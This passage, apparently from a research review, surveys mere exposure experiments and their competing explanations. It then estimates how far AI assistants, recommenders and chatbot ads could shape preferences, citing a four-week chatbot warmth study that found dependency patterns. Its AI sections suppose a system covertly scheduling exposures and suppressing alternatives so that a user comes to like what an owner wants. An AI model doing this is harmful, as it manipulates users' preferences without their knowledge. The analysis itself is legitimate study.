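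| What the person is unaware of | In the commuter's case | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus when it appears | Never consciously sees the logo | Ask after each showing whether they saw anything |
| Having met it before | Sees the logo but forgets it | Mix old and new logos and ask which ones they have seen |
| Its influence on their liking | Remembers the poster but puts the liking down to the colours | Ask why they like it, or tell some people about the influence |
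| Somebody's plan to expose them | Doesn't know that the company booked every poster on the route | Tell some people about the plan and keep it from others |

A person can be unaware of one of these and aware of the rest. Researchers disagree about unconscious liking partly because some have tested for one kind of unawareness and drawn conclusions about another.

### Things people don't consciously see

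The best-known experiment appears in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980). The researchers told 24 people that slides would flash by too quickly to make out, then showed each person ten irregular black octagons five times each, for one millisecond at a time. People can recognise such dark shapes even after very short flashes, so the researchers also dimmed the light to a level at which people in preliminary tests could not tell which shapes they had seen.

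Afterwards people looked at ten pairs of octagons, each with one old and one new, for a second per pair. They said which they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. They preferred the old octagon 60 per cent of the time but picked it as the one they had seen only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred the old octagon more often than the new one, compared with about nine if everyone had chosen at random (a calculated figure). People who felt surer that they had seen an octagon were no more accurate.

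This is good evidence that exposure can make people like a shape more even if they don't recognise it later. It is weaker evidence that participants never saw the shapes. They had to say aloud when each flash came, so they knew something was there, and nobody asked them at the time what they could make out.

In 1992, Bornstein and D'Agostino went further and reported that brief showings increase liking more than long ones. They showed people stimuli for either 5 or 500 milliseconds, up to 20 times each (summarised in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013). More showings improved recognition only for the 500-millisecond stimuli. Liking rose for both, but more for the 5-millisecond ones. They concluded that awareness is unnecessary for liking to grow and even hinders it.

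But the long showings lasted a hundred times as long as the short ones, so boredom might explain the difference. According to *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect* (Stafford and Grimes, 2012), Bornstein also suggested boredom when his 1989 meta-analysis found larger effects for subliminal showings. The meta-analysis compared only nine subliminal experiments with more than 200 others.

Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, found that repeated brief showings can also improve people's mood. They showed 74 students Chinese characters for 5 milliseconds, each followed by a pattern of dots to mask it. Some students saw five characters five times each, and the others saw 25 characters once each. The repeated group chose happier faces to represent their mood (2.75 against 2.26 on a five-point scale). In a second experiment with 205 students, repetition raised liking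 for the repeated images, for similar new ones and even for unrelated ones, such as polygons when students had seen Chinese characters.

A better mood could therefore explain some of the extra liking when researchers compare people who were shown repeated images with people who were not. It can't explain the octagon result, because each person chose between an old octagon and a new one while in the same mood. Monahan and colleagues also did not report checking whether the students could see the images. They told students about the flashes beforehand, and in the second experiment a beep signaled each one.

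Other researchers did not find that liking grows without awareness. In the three experiments Fox and Burns (1993) reported in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, people did not come to like stimuli they couldn't recognise, whether or not the stimuli were meaningful. Newell and Shanks (2007) also ran three experiments, comparing showings of 40 and 400 milliseconds. Liking rose only for the stimuli that people had seen most often and for longest, which they also recognised best.

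Newell then worked with de Zilva and colleagues to hide images for longer, using continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a still image while the other sees rapidly changing patterns. People usually notice only the patterns, even when the image stays up for a whole second. The researchers could therefore show hidden and visible images for the same length of time. After every showing they asked students whether they had seen an image, and sometimes they showed only the patterns, to catch students who said yes regardless.

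In the first experiment, 1,005 students saw meaningless shapes, and in the second, 240 other students saw faces. Each image appeared up to 20 times. If a student reported seeing a hidden image even once, the researchers dropped that image from the student's results. The table shows how strongly ratings rose with the number of showings. Its d values describe trends within each person, so they aren't directly comparable with the average from Bornstein's meta-analysis.

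| Images | Students with complete results | Rise in liking (d) | Rise in recognition (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shapes | 842 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Hidden shapes | 597 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Visible faces | 188 | 0.86 | 2.47 |
| Hidden faces | 78 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In the first experiment, liking rose reliably for the visible shapes but not for the hidden ones. The difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment can't show that awareness mattered. The researchers thought the shapes had been too hard to tell apart, so they switched to faces. Among the 65 students with complete results for both visible and hidden faces, the difference was significant.

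The second experiment is better evidence that people have to see something before exposure makes them like it. Still, the patterns may have hidden the faces too well. Researchers disagree about how much the brain processes an image under continuous flash suppression, and liking might still grow if the image were hidden by a less disruptive method. With only 78 students, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the hidden faces.

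Some later work does report an effect. In *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues (2014) showed people patterns too faintly or briefly to identify and measured the viewers' pupils, which widen with mental effort. Pupils were smaller on average when exposure later increased liking than when it didn't. This fits the idea that people like what takes less effort to process. However, people may still have been aware of seeing something, even if they couldn't identify the patterns.

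Nobody has yet shown convincingly that things people never see can affect what they like. The positive results mostly come from experiments that did not ask people at the time what they saw. Many people fear such an effect from subliminal advertising, and some laws ban subliminal techniques.

### Why a later memory test is a poor guide to what people saw

A recognition test at the end of a session measures memory, so it can miss a shape that somebody saw clearly but forgot ten minutes later, especially after rating a dozen others. In the experiments by de Zilva and colleagues, 36 per cent of students in the first and 64 per cent in the second reported seeing at least one image that the patterns should have hidden. The researchers write that a later recognition test would not have excluded any of these students. Students also liked images slightly more the more often the images became visible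 (r = 0.04 for shapes and 0.14 for faces), so glimpses could produce an effect that looks unconscious.

Luck can also make people seem unaware when they aren't. Suppose someone can tell old octagons from new ones 60 per cent of the time. On a test with ten pairs, that person will still get five or fewer right more than a third of the time. A researcher who keeps only the low scorers will therefore count some people as unaware who would do better on a second test. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, describe this regression to the mean as a reason not to pick out "unaware" people after the fact. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc avoided the problem by averaging everyone's answers.

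When experimenters ask people at the time of exposure whether they saw an image, the answers depend partly on how cautious each person is. Someone who glimpses a shape but isn't certain may report seeing nothing. The experimenters could instead ask people to pick the image they had just seen from a pair, but this would show the image again and add to the exposure.

The two methods can also disagree, since some people who report seeing nothing still pick the right image more often than they would by chance. Some researchers take this as proof of unconscious perception, while others conclude that these people did see something. In a 2025 experiment that Jimenez and colleagues review, researchers collected both measures on every trial and got similar results after converting them to the same scale. This suggests that the timing of the questions may matter more than the choice of measure.

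### Things people have seen but forgotten

It is much easier to show that people come to like things they saw or heard but don't remember. Fang's readers came to like a banner they couldn't reliably tell from new ones, and Szpunar's background listeners did the same with sequences of piano notes. Better memory doesn't always increase the effect. In an experiment from *Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014), people who processed material more deeply recognised it better, but this did not change how much exposure raised their liking for nonwords.

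But exposure can also increase liking for things people remember seeing. Stafford and Grimes put ten unfamiliar logos in the corner of the slides during three lectures of a psychology course. Each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total, and the lecturers never mentioned them. Three days after the last of these lectures, 230 students chose between the old logos and ten new ones. They preferred the old ones about 60 per cent of the time and recognised them 57 per cent of the time. They favoured old logos even when they didn't recognise them, but more strongly when they did.

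Stafford and Grimes conclude that recognition strengthens the effect, but students may also have thought they recognised a logo because they liked it. When students were sure they had seen a logo that was actually new, they preferred it 63 per cent of the time. Everyone also saw the same ten logos during the lectures, so these may have been slightly more attractive to begin with. Earlier ratings had been close to neutral for all 20 logos, which makes this less likely, but varying which logos each student saw, as Zajonc did with nonsense words, would have ruled it out.

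### Pairings that people don't notice

In evaluative conditioning, people may see two things clearly without noticing that they keep appearing together. Olson and Fazio introduced the surveillance task in 2001 to test whether such pairings still affect liking. Participants play a security guard who watches a stream of words and pictures for certain targets. In the stream, one Pokémon character always appears with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Olson and Fazio reported that participants preferred the first character even if they couldn't describe the pairings afterwards.

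Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, show that the result depended on how the researchers decided who was aware. Olson and Fazio's original rule classed people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings. Under that rule, the supposedly unaware people slightly preferred the character shown with pleasant pictures, with an effect size of 0.12, which can be read like d. Under three other rules, there was no reliable effect. Olson and Fazio considered the replication successful, but some of their co-authors saw it as evidence against the original finding.

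Kurdi and colleagues found that 333 people whom the original rule classed as unaware had noticed something, such as one of the two pairings. Among the 665 people whom none of the four rules classed as aware, the effect was 0.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.10.

This strict rule may exclude too many people. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, point out that people use their liking to answer questions about what they remember. Someone who has come to like a Pokémon without knowing why may guess that it appeared with pleasant pictures. The researchers would then class that person as aware and exclude them, even though their liking grew without awareness.

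Individual tastes can also mislead researchers, who often ask whether an item appeared with something positive or negative and treat a wrong answer as a sign that the person was unaware of the pairing. But someone who is afraid of dogs may remember that the item appeared with a puppy and answer "negative". That person will also like the item less, which looks like conditioning without awareness, in the wrong direction.

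Ingendahl and colleagues corrected for this in four experiments with 502 people by asking how each person felt about the pictures. In the first three, the correction removed the backward effect, but no effect in the expected direction appeared. In the fourth, 100 people saw each of 48 items paired with a picture only once and remembered the pairings barely better than chance. The effect ran backwards even after the correction, probably because people based their answers on how much they liked the items. The researchers advise against using such memory questions to estimate conditioning without awareness.

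In a newer method, people say whether they are remembering or guessing. Waroquier and colleagues reported in 2020 that pairings affected liking even when people said they were guessing, but Stahl and colleagues did not replicate this in 2023. Experiments that hid the pairings by showing them very briefly or using continuous flash suppression have mostly found no effect on liking. Researchers have therefore not established that evaluative conditioning works without awareness, though the biases in the memory questions make it hard to rule out.

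### Influence that people don't recognise

Someone who remembers a poster may still not realise that seeing it changed their taste. In 1994 Bornstein and D'Agostino told some people that they had seen every item in a test before, and others that every item was new. According to de Zilva and colleagues, exposure had a weaker effect on liking in the first group than in the second. People who believe they have seen something before may attribute some of their good feeling to familiarity and discount that part.

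In Fang's second banner experiment, the repeated banner likewise lost its advantage when students could attribute their feelings to background music. Both experiments suggest that exposure works best when people attribute the feeling it produces to the thing itself.

Liking therefore probably often grows without people recognising why, but neither experiment measured how often this happens. Researchers could ask people to explain each preference and count how many mention having seen the item before. Recognising the influence may weaken the effect without removing it, and a vague warning may do little, as in Fang's experiment.

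### Plans that people don't know about

In most experiments where exposure increased liking, the researchers hid their purpose. Zajonc told people they were learning to pronounce foreign words, and Saegert's students thought they were in a study of taste. None of the students in Stafford and Grimes's lectures asked about the logos. The people who saw Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's octagons knew that slides would flash, but they didn't know that the researchers expected them to prefer the octagons they had already seen. So liking can grow when people don't know that somebody has arranged what they see.

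The same secrecy makes it hard to say whether telling people would stop the effect. Researchers often exclude anyone who works out what an experiment is about, because such people may give the answers they think the researchers want. An experiment in *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* excluded one such person, and the other 24 preferred advertising images they had seen before to new ones, by about half a standard deviation of the differences between people.

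Madison and Schiölde's listeners knew they would hear the same excerpts every day and still came to like them more. But they didn't necessarily know the purpose of the repetition, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings. A better test would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants what they will see, how often, and that repetition tends to increase liking. If their liking rose as much as everyone else's, telling people about planned repetition would not be enough to prevent its effect.

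## Why would familiarity lead to liking?

Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations for the mere exposure effect, and none fits all the evidence. According to some, repetition changes how people feel about a thing, because they stop being wary of it or enjoy how easy it has become to take in. According to others, people draw a conclusion from that ease or from how often the thing turns up, perhaps without noticing. Growing evidence suggests that how often something appears compared with the things around it also matters.

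### Losing a wariness of new things

Zajonc's own explanation is that people are slightly wary of unfamiliar things, even innocent-looking ones, because they might be harmful. When people meet something again and nothing bad happens, the wariness fades and they feel better about it. Zajonc (2001), in *Mere Exposure*, compared this to classical conditioning, in which Pavlov's dogs learned to drool at a signal that food was coming. On his account, people who keep meeting a harmless object learn from the absence of anything unpleasant, rather than from an event like the arrival of food.

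If he is right, people should feel less uneasy about things they have seen often, and this drop in unease should account for the rise in liking. Mrkva and Van Boven tested this with 100 American adults, who saw Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting up to nine times each. On a scale from 1 (not at all uneasy) to 5, average unease was 2.00 for items people had never seen and 1.77 for items they had seen nine times. The drop accounted for only a small part of the rise in liking. In a later experiment, people liked the more frequent items better without feeling any less uneasy about them. These items were unlikely to frighten anyone, though, so wariness could matter more with a strange dog or an unknown berry.

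Another test is whether anxiety changes the effect. In *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect*, Ladd and Gabrieli (2015) had 24 people read nonsense words aloud and then choose between each of these and a new one. The participants chose the word they had read 59 per cent of the time. This preference was weaker in people who were generally more anxious, with a correlation of −0.34. In a second group of 43, the correlation between the preference and how anxious people felt that day was −0.26. Ladd and Gabrieli suggest that familiar things make people relax, and that anxious people relax less.

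Both correlations only just reached statistical significance. In the second group, anxiety before the task correlated at −0.42 with the preference, while anxiety afterwards had almost no correlation with it. An attempt to make some people more anxious failed, so the study can't show that anxiety weakens the effect. Earlier studies with cartoons and faces had found no link, or the opposite one. Zajonc's theory doesn't clearly predict either result, because anxious people might also have more wariness to lose.

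### Pleasure in what comes easily

People recognise a word or picture faster when they have seen it before. Some psychologists think that this ease, or fluency, feels pleasant in itself, so people come to like whatever they are looking at. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, suggest that ease may feel pleasant because it could be a sign that someone is close to working out what they are seeing, or that they already know enough to deal with it.

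On this view, repetition is only one way to create liking, and anything else that makes a picture easier to take in should work too. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz tested this in three experiments with 109 people (*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, 1998). They showed a matching image just before the picture, increased the picture's contrast with its background, or left the picture on the screen for longer. Each change made people judge the pictures prettier or like them more. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) extended the idea to beauty in general, including the appeal of symmetrical shapes.

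Ratings alone can't show that people felt any pleasure, so Winkielman and Cacioppo put sensors over the cheek muscle that people use to smile. The sensors pick up activity too slight to move the face. Pictures of everyday objects produced more of this activity when the researchers had made them easier to see. This result is hard to explain if ease produces no feeling. However, the researchers changed how easy the pictures were to see instead of repeating them, so the result doesn't show that repetition creates enough ease to account for the mere exposure effect.

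Ladd and Gabrieli found no link between how quickly people read words and which words they later preferred (1.33 seconds for the preferred words, 1.37 for the others). This is a weak test of whether ease leads to liking, because people were reading each word for the first time, before repetition could have made it easier. Speed may also be a poor measure of how easy something feels.

### Mistaking ease for liking

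Bornstein and D'Agostino proposed in 1994 that the ease of processing something familiar feels neither good nor bad, but people notice it and look for a reason. If an experimenter has just asked how much they like a character, they conclude that they must like it. If they remember seeing the character before, they attribute the ease to that and discount it. This would explain why the effect was weaker in people who believed they had seen everything already. It would also explain why *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) found brief showings more effective than long ones. However, later experiments cast doubt on liking without awareness.

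The same reasoning implies that repetition could raise ratings of almost any quality, and repetition has made things seem brighter and truer. It should also increase disliking when experimenters ask about that. But Seamon, McKenna and Binder found in 1998 that repetition raised judgements of liking and not of disliking. Defenders of the theory could reply with an argument George Mandler and colleagues made in 1987, that people may find a question about disliking unnatural, so they work out how much they like the thing and reverse the answer. Winkielman and Cacioppo therefore asked some people only about their positive reactions and others only about their negative ones. Ease of processing raised the positive ratings but not the negative ones.

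The banner ad experiments by Fang and colleagues support both views of fluency. Repetition increased positive reactions but not negative ones, which fits the view that ease feels pleasant. But it had no effect when students could attribute their feelings to music, which fits the view that people mistake ease for liking. Perhaps ease does feel pleasant, and people discount the pleasure when they think something else caused it.

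Online experiments by Van Dessel and colleagues count against a stricter version of the theory, in which people only seem to like a thing more because somebody asks them. In a reaction-time sorting task, people showed a preference for the more frequent word even when they had not yet rated either word. The preference remained even though both words appeared dozens of times during the task, which should have made them about equally easy to read. Troy Chenier also tested the theory of mistaken ease in a doctoral dissertation and reported finding no evidence for it.

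### Learning against tedium

Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory was meant to explain why liking can fall as well as rise with repeated exposure. As people learn about something new, it becomes less confusing and they like it more, but tedium also builds up. They learn less from each encounter, while each one adds at least as much tedium as the last, so liking eventually peaks and then declines.

An invented formula shows how the two factors set the position of the peak:

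change in liking = 1 − e^(−n/k) − cn.

Here n is the number of encounters, k is larger for things that take longer to learn, and c is the tedium that each encounter adds. With k at 5 and c at 0.02, liking peaks after about 12 encounters. If spacing out the encounters halves c to 0.01, the peak moves to 15. If c stays at 0.02 but the thing is more complex, so that k doubles to 10, the peak comes at about 16.

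The theory fits the experiments in which boredom weakened the effect, and Chenier reported that bored participants showed no effect. Its prediction about complexity has held for advertisements but not for music. The theory also doesn't explain why learning about something should make people like it. Fading wariness or growing ease could explain this.

Ratings may also decline for reasons other than tedium. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people who notice heavy repetition may decide it is a poor reason to like a word, and adjust their rating. In their first two experiments, people who correctly remembered which word had appeared more often rated a word they had seen twice 0.38 points higher than one they had never seen. They did not rate a word they had seen 12 times reliably higher than one they had seen once, although the sorting task still showed a preference for the more frequent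 word. The suggestion is plausible because 12 showings of one second each are not very tedious. But only the first comparison included a word people had never seen, which could also explain the different results.

### Inferring value from frequency

People could also reason their way to a preference, by noticing that one thing turns up more often than another and inferring that it is probably safe or good. If so, they shouldn't need to see it repeatedly. In *The Mere Exposure Instruction Effect*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues (2017) told people that one item would appear often and another rarely. Across seven experiments, this alone changed how people evaluated the items, if they remembered which one was supposed to be frequent.

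Ease of processing can't explain liking produced by an instruction alone, because nothing had been repeated. Some people may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, but the effect also appeared in reaction-time tasks, where that is harder to do. Still, an instruction and actual repeated exposure could create liking in different ways.

When people actually saw the items, the role of memory was less clear. The effects were reliable mainly among people who knew which item had appeared more often. But if remembered frequency drove liking, people who remembered the frequencies the wrong way round should have preferred the rarer item, and they had no preference. When the researchers pooled their indirect measures, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations among people who thought the items had appeared equally often, which was not reliably different from the 0.11 among those who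 remembered correctly.

Ladd and Gabrieli also cite studies in which patients with amnesia showed a normal mere exposure effect. These patients could hardly have reasoned from how often they had encountered something if they had forgotten the encounters. Van Dessel and colleagues accept that people may make such inferences without being aware of them. This would help answer the objection, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

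### Standing out from the rest

Mrkva and Van Boven explain the effect through salience, the degree to which something stands out from its surroundings, as a grey coat does on a rack of red ones. In a typical experiment, the items that appear most often stand out. People pay more attention to these items and go over them more in their minds. As a result, they like the items more, react to them more strongly and judge them more extremely.

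This would explain why, in the older experiments with Chinese characters, nine showings produced less liking when other characters appeared far more often. Mrkva and Van Boven tested relative frequency themselves with 192 people, who all saw some items nine times. One group saw the other items once or three times, while the second group saw them 18 or 27 times.

In each group, the most frequent items got the best ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the middle items and 0.05 for the least frequent. Once the researchers controlled for how frequent an item was relative to others in its group, the absolute number of showings had no detectable effect. These results support the theory, but they don't show that standing out has a strong influence, because the gap between the top and bottom averages was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

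Half the people in each group saw words with good meanings, such as "triumph", and unfamiliar words that supposedly meant something good. The rest saw bad ones, such as "vomit". Ratings of the good words rose from 0.67 for the least frequent to 0.96 for the most frequent. Ratings of the bad words barely changed, from −0.60 to −0.57, as Mrkva and Van Boven had predicted.

They also asked people how much each item had stood out. In the experiment with 100 adults, these answers accounted for about three times as much of the rise in liking as ease or unease did. This is weaker evidence than the frequency experiment, since liking an item may lead people to say it stood out.

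### Why the effect shrinks when people see only one thing

Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found that repeated exposure had a moderate effect on liking when experiments mixed several items in one series, and no significant effect when they showed a single item. According to Mrkva and Van Boven, a single item already stands out, so showing it again adds little.

They tested a similar situation with 400 people. Some saw a series in which items appeared one, three or nine times. Others saw only two items, both equally often. The table gives the average liking on a scale from −3 to 3.

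| Times people saw the item | Series with different frequencies | Series with equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

When all the items in a series appeared equally often, one showing produced most of the liking that nine did. Going from one showing to nine added only 0.22 points in these series, compared with 0.52 in series where some items appeared more often than others. The smaller gain was still statistically reliable, so the absolute number of showings does seem to have some effect.

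Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people notice ease mainly when it differs from what they expected, much as they notice a suitcase that is lighter than it looks. In a 2009 experiment by Dechêne and colleagues, repetition raised liking only when people rated the old items alongside new ones. A list of only old items, or a series that repeats a single item, includes nothing harder to process for comparison. Other theories can explain the same pattern. People who infer value from frequency would also have nothing to compare, and seeing the same picture over and over is more tedious than seeing a mixture.

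People can still come to like a single item more under some conditions, as they did with the weekly photograph in Moreland and Zajonc's experiment. The inverted U that Montoya and colleagues found was not limited to mixtures.

### Which explanations fit which findings

In the table below, "yes" means the explanation predicts the finding, "partly" means it does so only with an extra assumption, and "no" means it gives no reason to expect the finding or predicts the opposite. The findings about brief showings and anxious people are uncertain.

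| Explanation | Boredom weakens the effect | Brief showings work better | Disliked things gain little | Relative frequency matters | Anxious people show a weaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading wariness | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Pleasant ease | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ease mistaken for liking | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Learning and tedium | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
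| Inference from frequency | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Standing out | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of the extra assumptions are reasonable. For instance, short showings may leave less time for boredom, and something that appears constantly may stop standing out. Others are convenient but less convincing. The idea that liking grows as wariness fades fits the anxiety results only if we assume that anxious people fail to relax, rather than that they have more wariness to lose.

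Most of the explanations can be true together. Mrkva and Van Boven showed this for two of them, ease and standing out. They showed 180 people nine items at once, all for the same length of time. One item was a different shade of grey from the rest, and the researchers varied whether it was easy or hard to read against the background.

| | Item stood out | Item did not stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 0.77 | 0.27 |
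| Hard to read | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Both qualities raised liking by similar amounts. Boredom could then reduce liking, regardless of what had raised it. If a new thing is at all alarming, liking could also increase further as people become less wary of it.

The explanations conflict most over the role of memory. If people mistake ease of processing for liking, remembering the earlier exposures should weaken the effect. If they infer value from how often they have encountered something, they need some record of that frequency. Stafford and Grimes's results with logos shown in lectures and most of Van Dessel's results support the second prediction, but the amnesia studies show that conscious memory isn't always necessary.

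Experiments on mood challenge several of the theories. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* reports four experiments that put people in a good or bad mood before or after the exposures. The theories of fading wariness, reduced uncertainty and fluency led to different predictions about how mood would alter the effect. The mood inductions worked and the mere exposure effect appeared consistently, but mood made no difference to it, and the results did not support any of the three theories well. No theory easily explains why Montoya and colleagues found an inverted U for pictures but not for sounds.

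The theories are also little help in predicting when the effect will not appear. Pestonji (2022), in *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, set out to compare the two fluency accounts but found no mere exposure effect in the first three of seven experiments. Pestonji then used methods from two earlier studies that had reported strong effects, and found the effect.

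## How far could an AI system create preferences by repeated exposure?

An AI system could probably create small preferences by repeated exposure, enough to change some choices between things a person likes about equally. It would seldom make people choose something they clearly like less. This estimate comes from experiments without AI. There seems to be no published trial in which an AI system scheduled how often people encountered something and researchers then measured how much they liked it.

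### What an assistant could control

An assistant that someone uses every day, or a recommender that picks most of their music, deals with one person at a time, whereas a television advertiser chooses how often an ad runs without knowing who is watching. Suppose the owner of a music app wants a listener to like a new band. The app could play one of the band's songs a day instead of twelve in an afternoon, and play it while the listener is cooking. It could leave out similar bands, since people tend to prefer things they encounter more often than the alternatives. If the listener started skipping the song, the app could drop it for two weeks.

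Online advertisers can do some of this, for example by limiting how many times each person sees an ad. But they control only a small part of what that person sees in a day, and they rarely find out whether the person liked the product better afterwards, which an assistant could learn by asking.

Asking people how much they like an ad would help a system decide when to stop showing it, because people tire at different points. After ten showings, some would be bored and others would still be warming to it. A system that tracked each person could stop near the point where that person's liking peaks, but better timing wouldn't raise the peak. A music system that relied on skips might misjudge the peak, because people also skip songs they like.

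Over months of contact, each additional showing may add less liking. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, 180 daily showings would raise liking only about 1.6 times as much as 25 showings, even if boredom never set in. Having months helps mainly because the system can leave long gaps between showings.

Some effects of changing what people see build up slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reviews long experiments at technology companies. When YouTube varied the recommendations on its home page, more users watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. These experiments suggest that a trial lasting a few weeks could miss part of an effect, but they don't show that anyone came to like a particular video or product more.

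### How many choices would exposure change?

A simple model gives a rough idea. Imagine that many people choose between two options and each person picks the one they like better. Liking for each option follows a bell curve with the same spread, and how much someone likes one option is unrelated to how much they like the other. Exposure raises liking for one option by d standard deviations, and price and habit play no part. Then

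share choosing the exposed option = Φ((d − g) ÷ √2),

where g is how far behind that option starts, in standard deviations, and Φ converts the result into a proportion using the bell curve. The √2 is there because the gap between two unrelated ratings varies more than either rating does.

| Effect of exposure | Both options equally liked at first | Exposed option one standard deviation behind |
|---|---|---|
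| None | 50% | 24% |
| d = 0.17 | 55% | 28% |
| r = 0.26 (d of about 0.54) | 65% | 37% |

The lower effect comes from de Zilva and colleagues' work on visible shapes, although their d measures a trend within each person and fits this formula only loosely. The higher effect is Bornstein's average, which may be inflated. Even with the higher effect, most people choose the option that was ahead.

The shares also depend on how closely a person's likings for the two options are correlated. Someone who likes one brand of coffee often likes another. If the correlation is 0.5, the shares for equally liked options become about 57 and 70 per cent. Exposure would probably change real purchases less than this.

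If a million people were choosing between two equally liked products, even the smaller effect would change the choices of about 48,000 of them, so a company would have good reason to want it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that persistent, personalised AI helps form people's preferences, so developers should manage this influence as well as satisfy existing preferences. Their argument is conceptual and adds no new data, but they cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. In the calculation, exposure similarly changes more choices when neither option has a clear lead.

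### Four weeks with the same chatbot

The best evidence on how people's feelings change over weeks of contact with an AI system comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used the same version throughout, one of five that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendly.

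All five versions used Llama, an open model from Meta. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. Adding the pattern made the chatbot joke, express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the chatbot distant. The versions used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a style that comes from written instructions, but the steered style persisted in the researchers' tests.

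Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Every Friday they answered questions about their attachment to it.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the whole trial, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points overall. People rated the warm and cool versions about equally helpful throughout.

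The moderately warm version, at 0.5, was the most appealing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became warmer over that period. The median model from 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale.

### Liking something less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. A rise in use is therefore poor evidence that exposure has made people like something more.

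To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress grew by 1.92 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.70 points a week. The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had each gone up or down.

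| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Liking fell while wanting rose in 23.0 per cent of participants, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, one more will show this pattern. When they compared warm chatbots discussing personal matters with cool ones discussing politics, the estimate was one extra person in every 11.

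The sorting is crude because someone whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as someone who came to find the chatbot tiresome. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so the end of the study may partly explain the rise.

Other results still suggest that warm chatbots increased wanting. People who had used one were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. Using a warm chatbot for a month rather than a cool one had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

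### Is the rise mere exposure?

Mere exposure may not be the only reason people rated the cool chatbots higher after repeated conversations. The chatbots also answered questions and offered advice, and people may have learned how to get more out of them.

Both groups had the same number of meetings, so that number alone can't explain why one group's ratings rose and the other's fell. Jokes and confessions may become tedious sooner than plain answers. People may also have adjusted their expectations, so that a manner they found charming or cold in the first week seemed normal by the fourth. Dropout probably doesn't explain the result, since 91 per cent of those who began the conversations reached the final session, with no difference between versions.

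To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot in only one session and answered questions again about a month later. The people with a month of contact were keener on future AI companionship. When offered a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, their odds of accepting were also about twice as high as those of people who had one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, people who sign up for four weeks of conversations may like chatbots more to begin with.

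### Ads and product mentions in chatbots

Companies already advertise in chatbots on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT since ads began just over eight months earlier, and that ads were available in 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them see ads.

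According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets each conversation and suggests possible ads, separately from the system that writes the answers. A person's chat history and location also affect which ads appear, unless they turn personalisation off, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a newsletter report on the early tests. OpenAI therefore has much of the information it would need to schedule exposures for each person.

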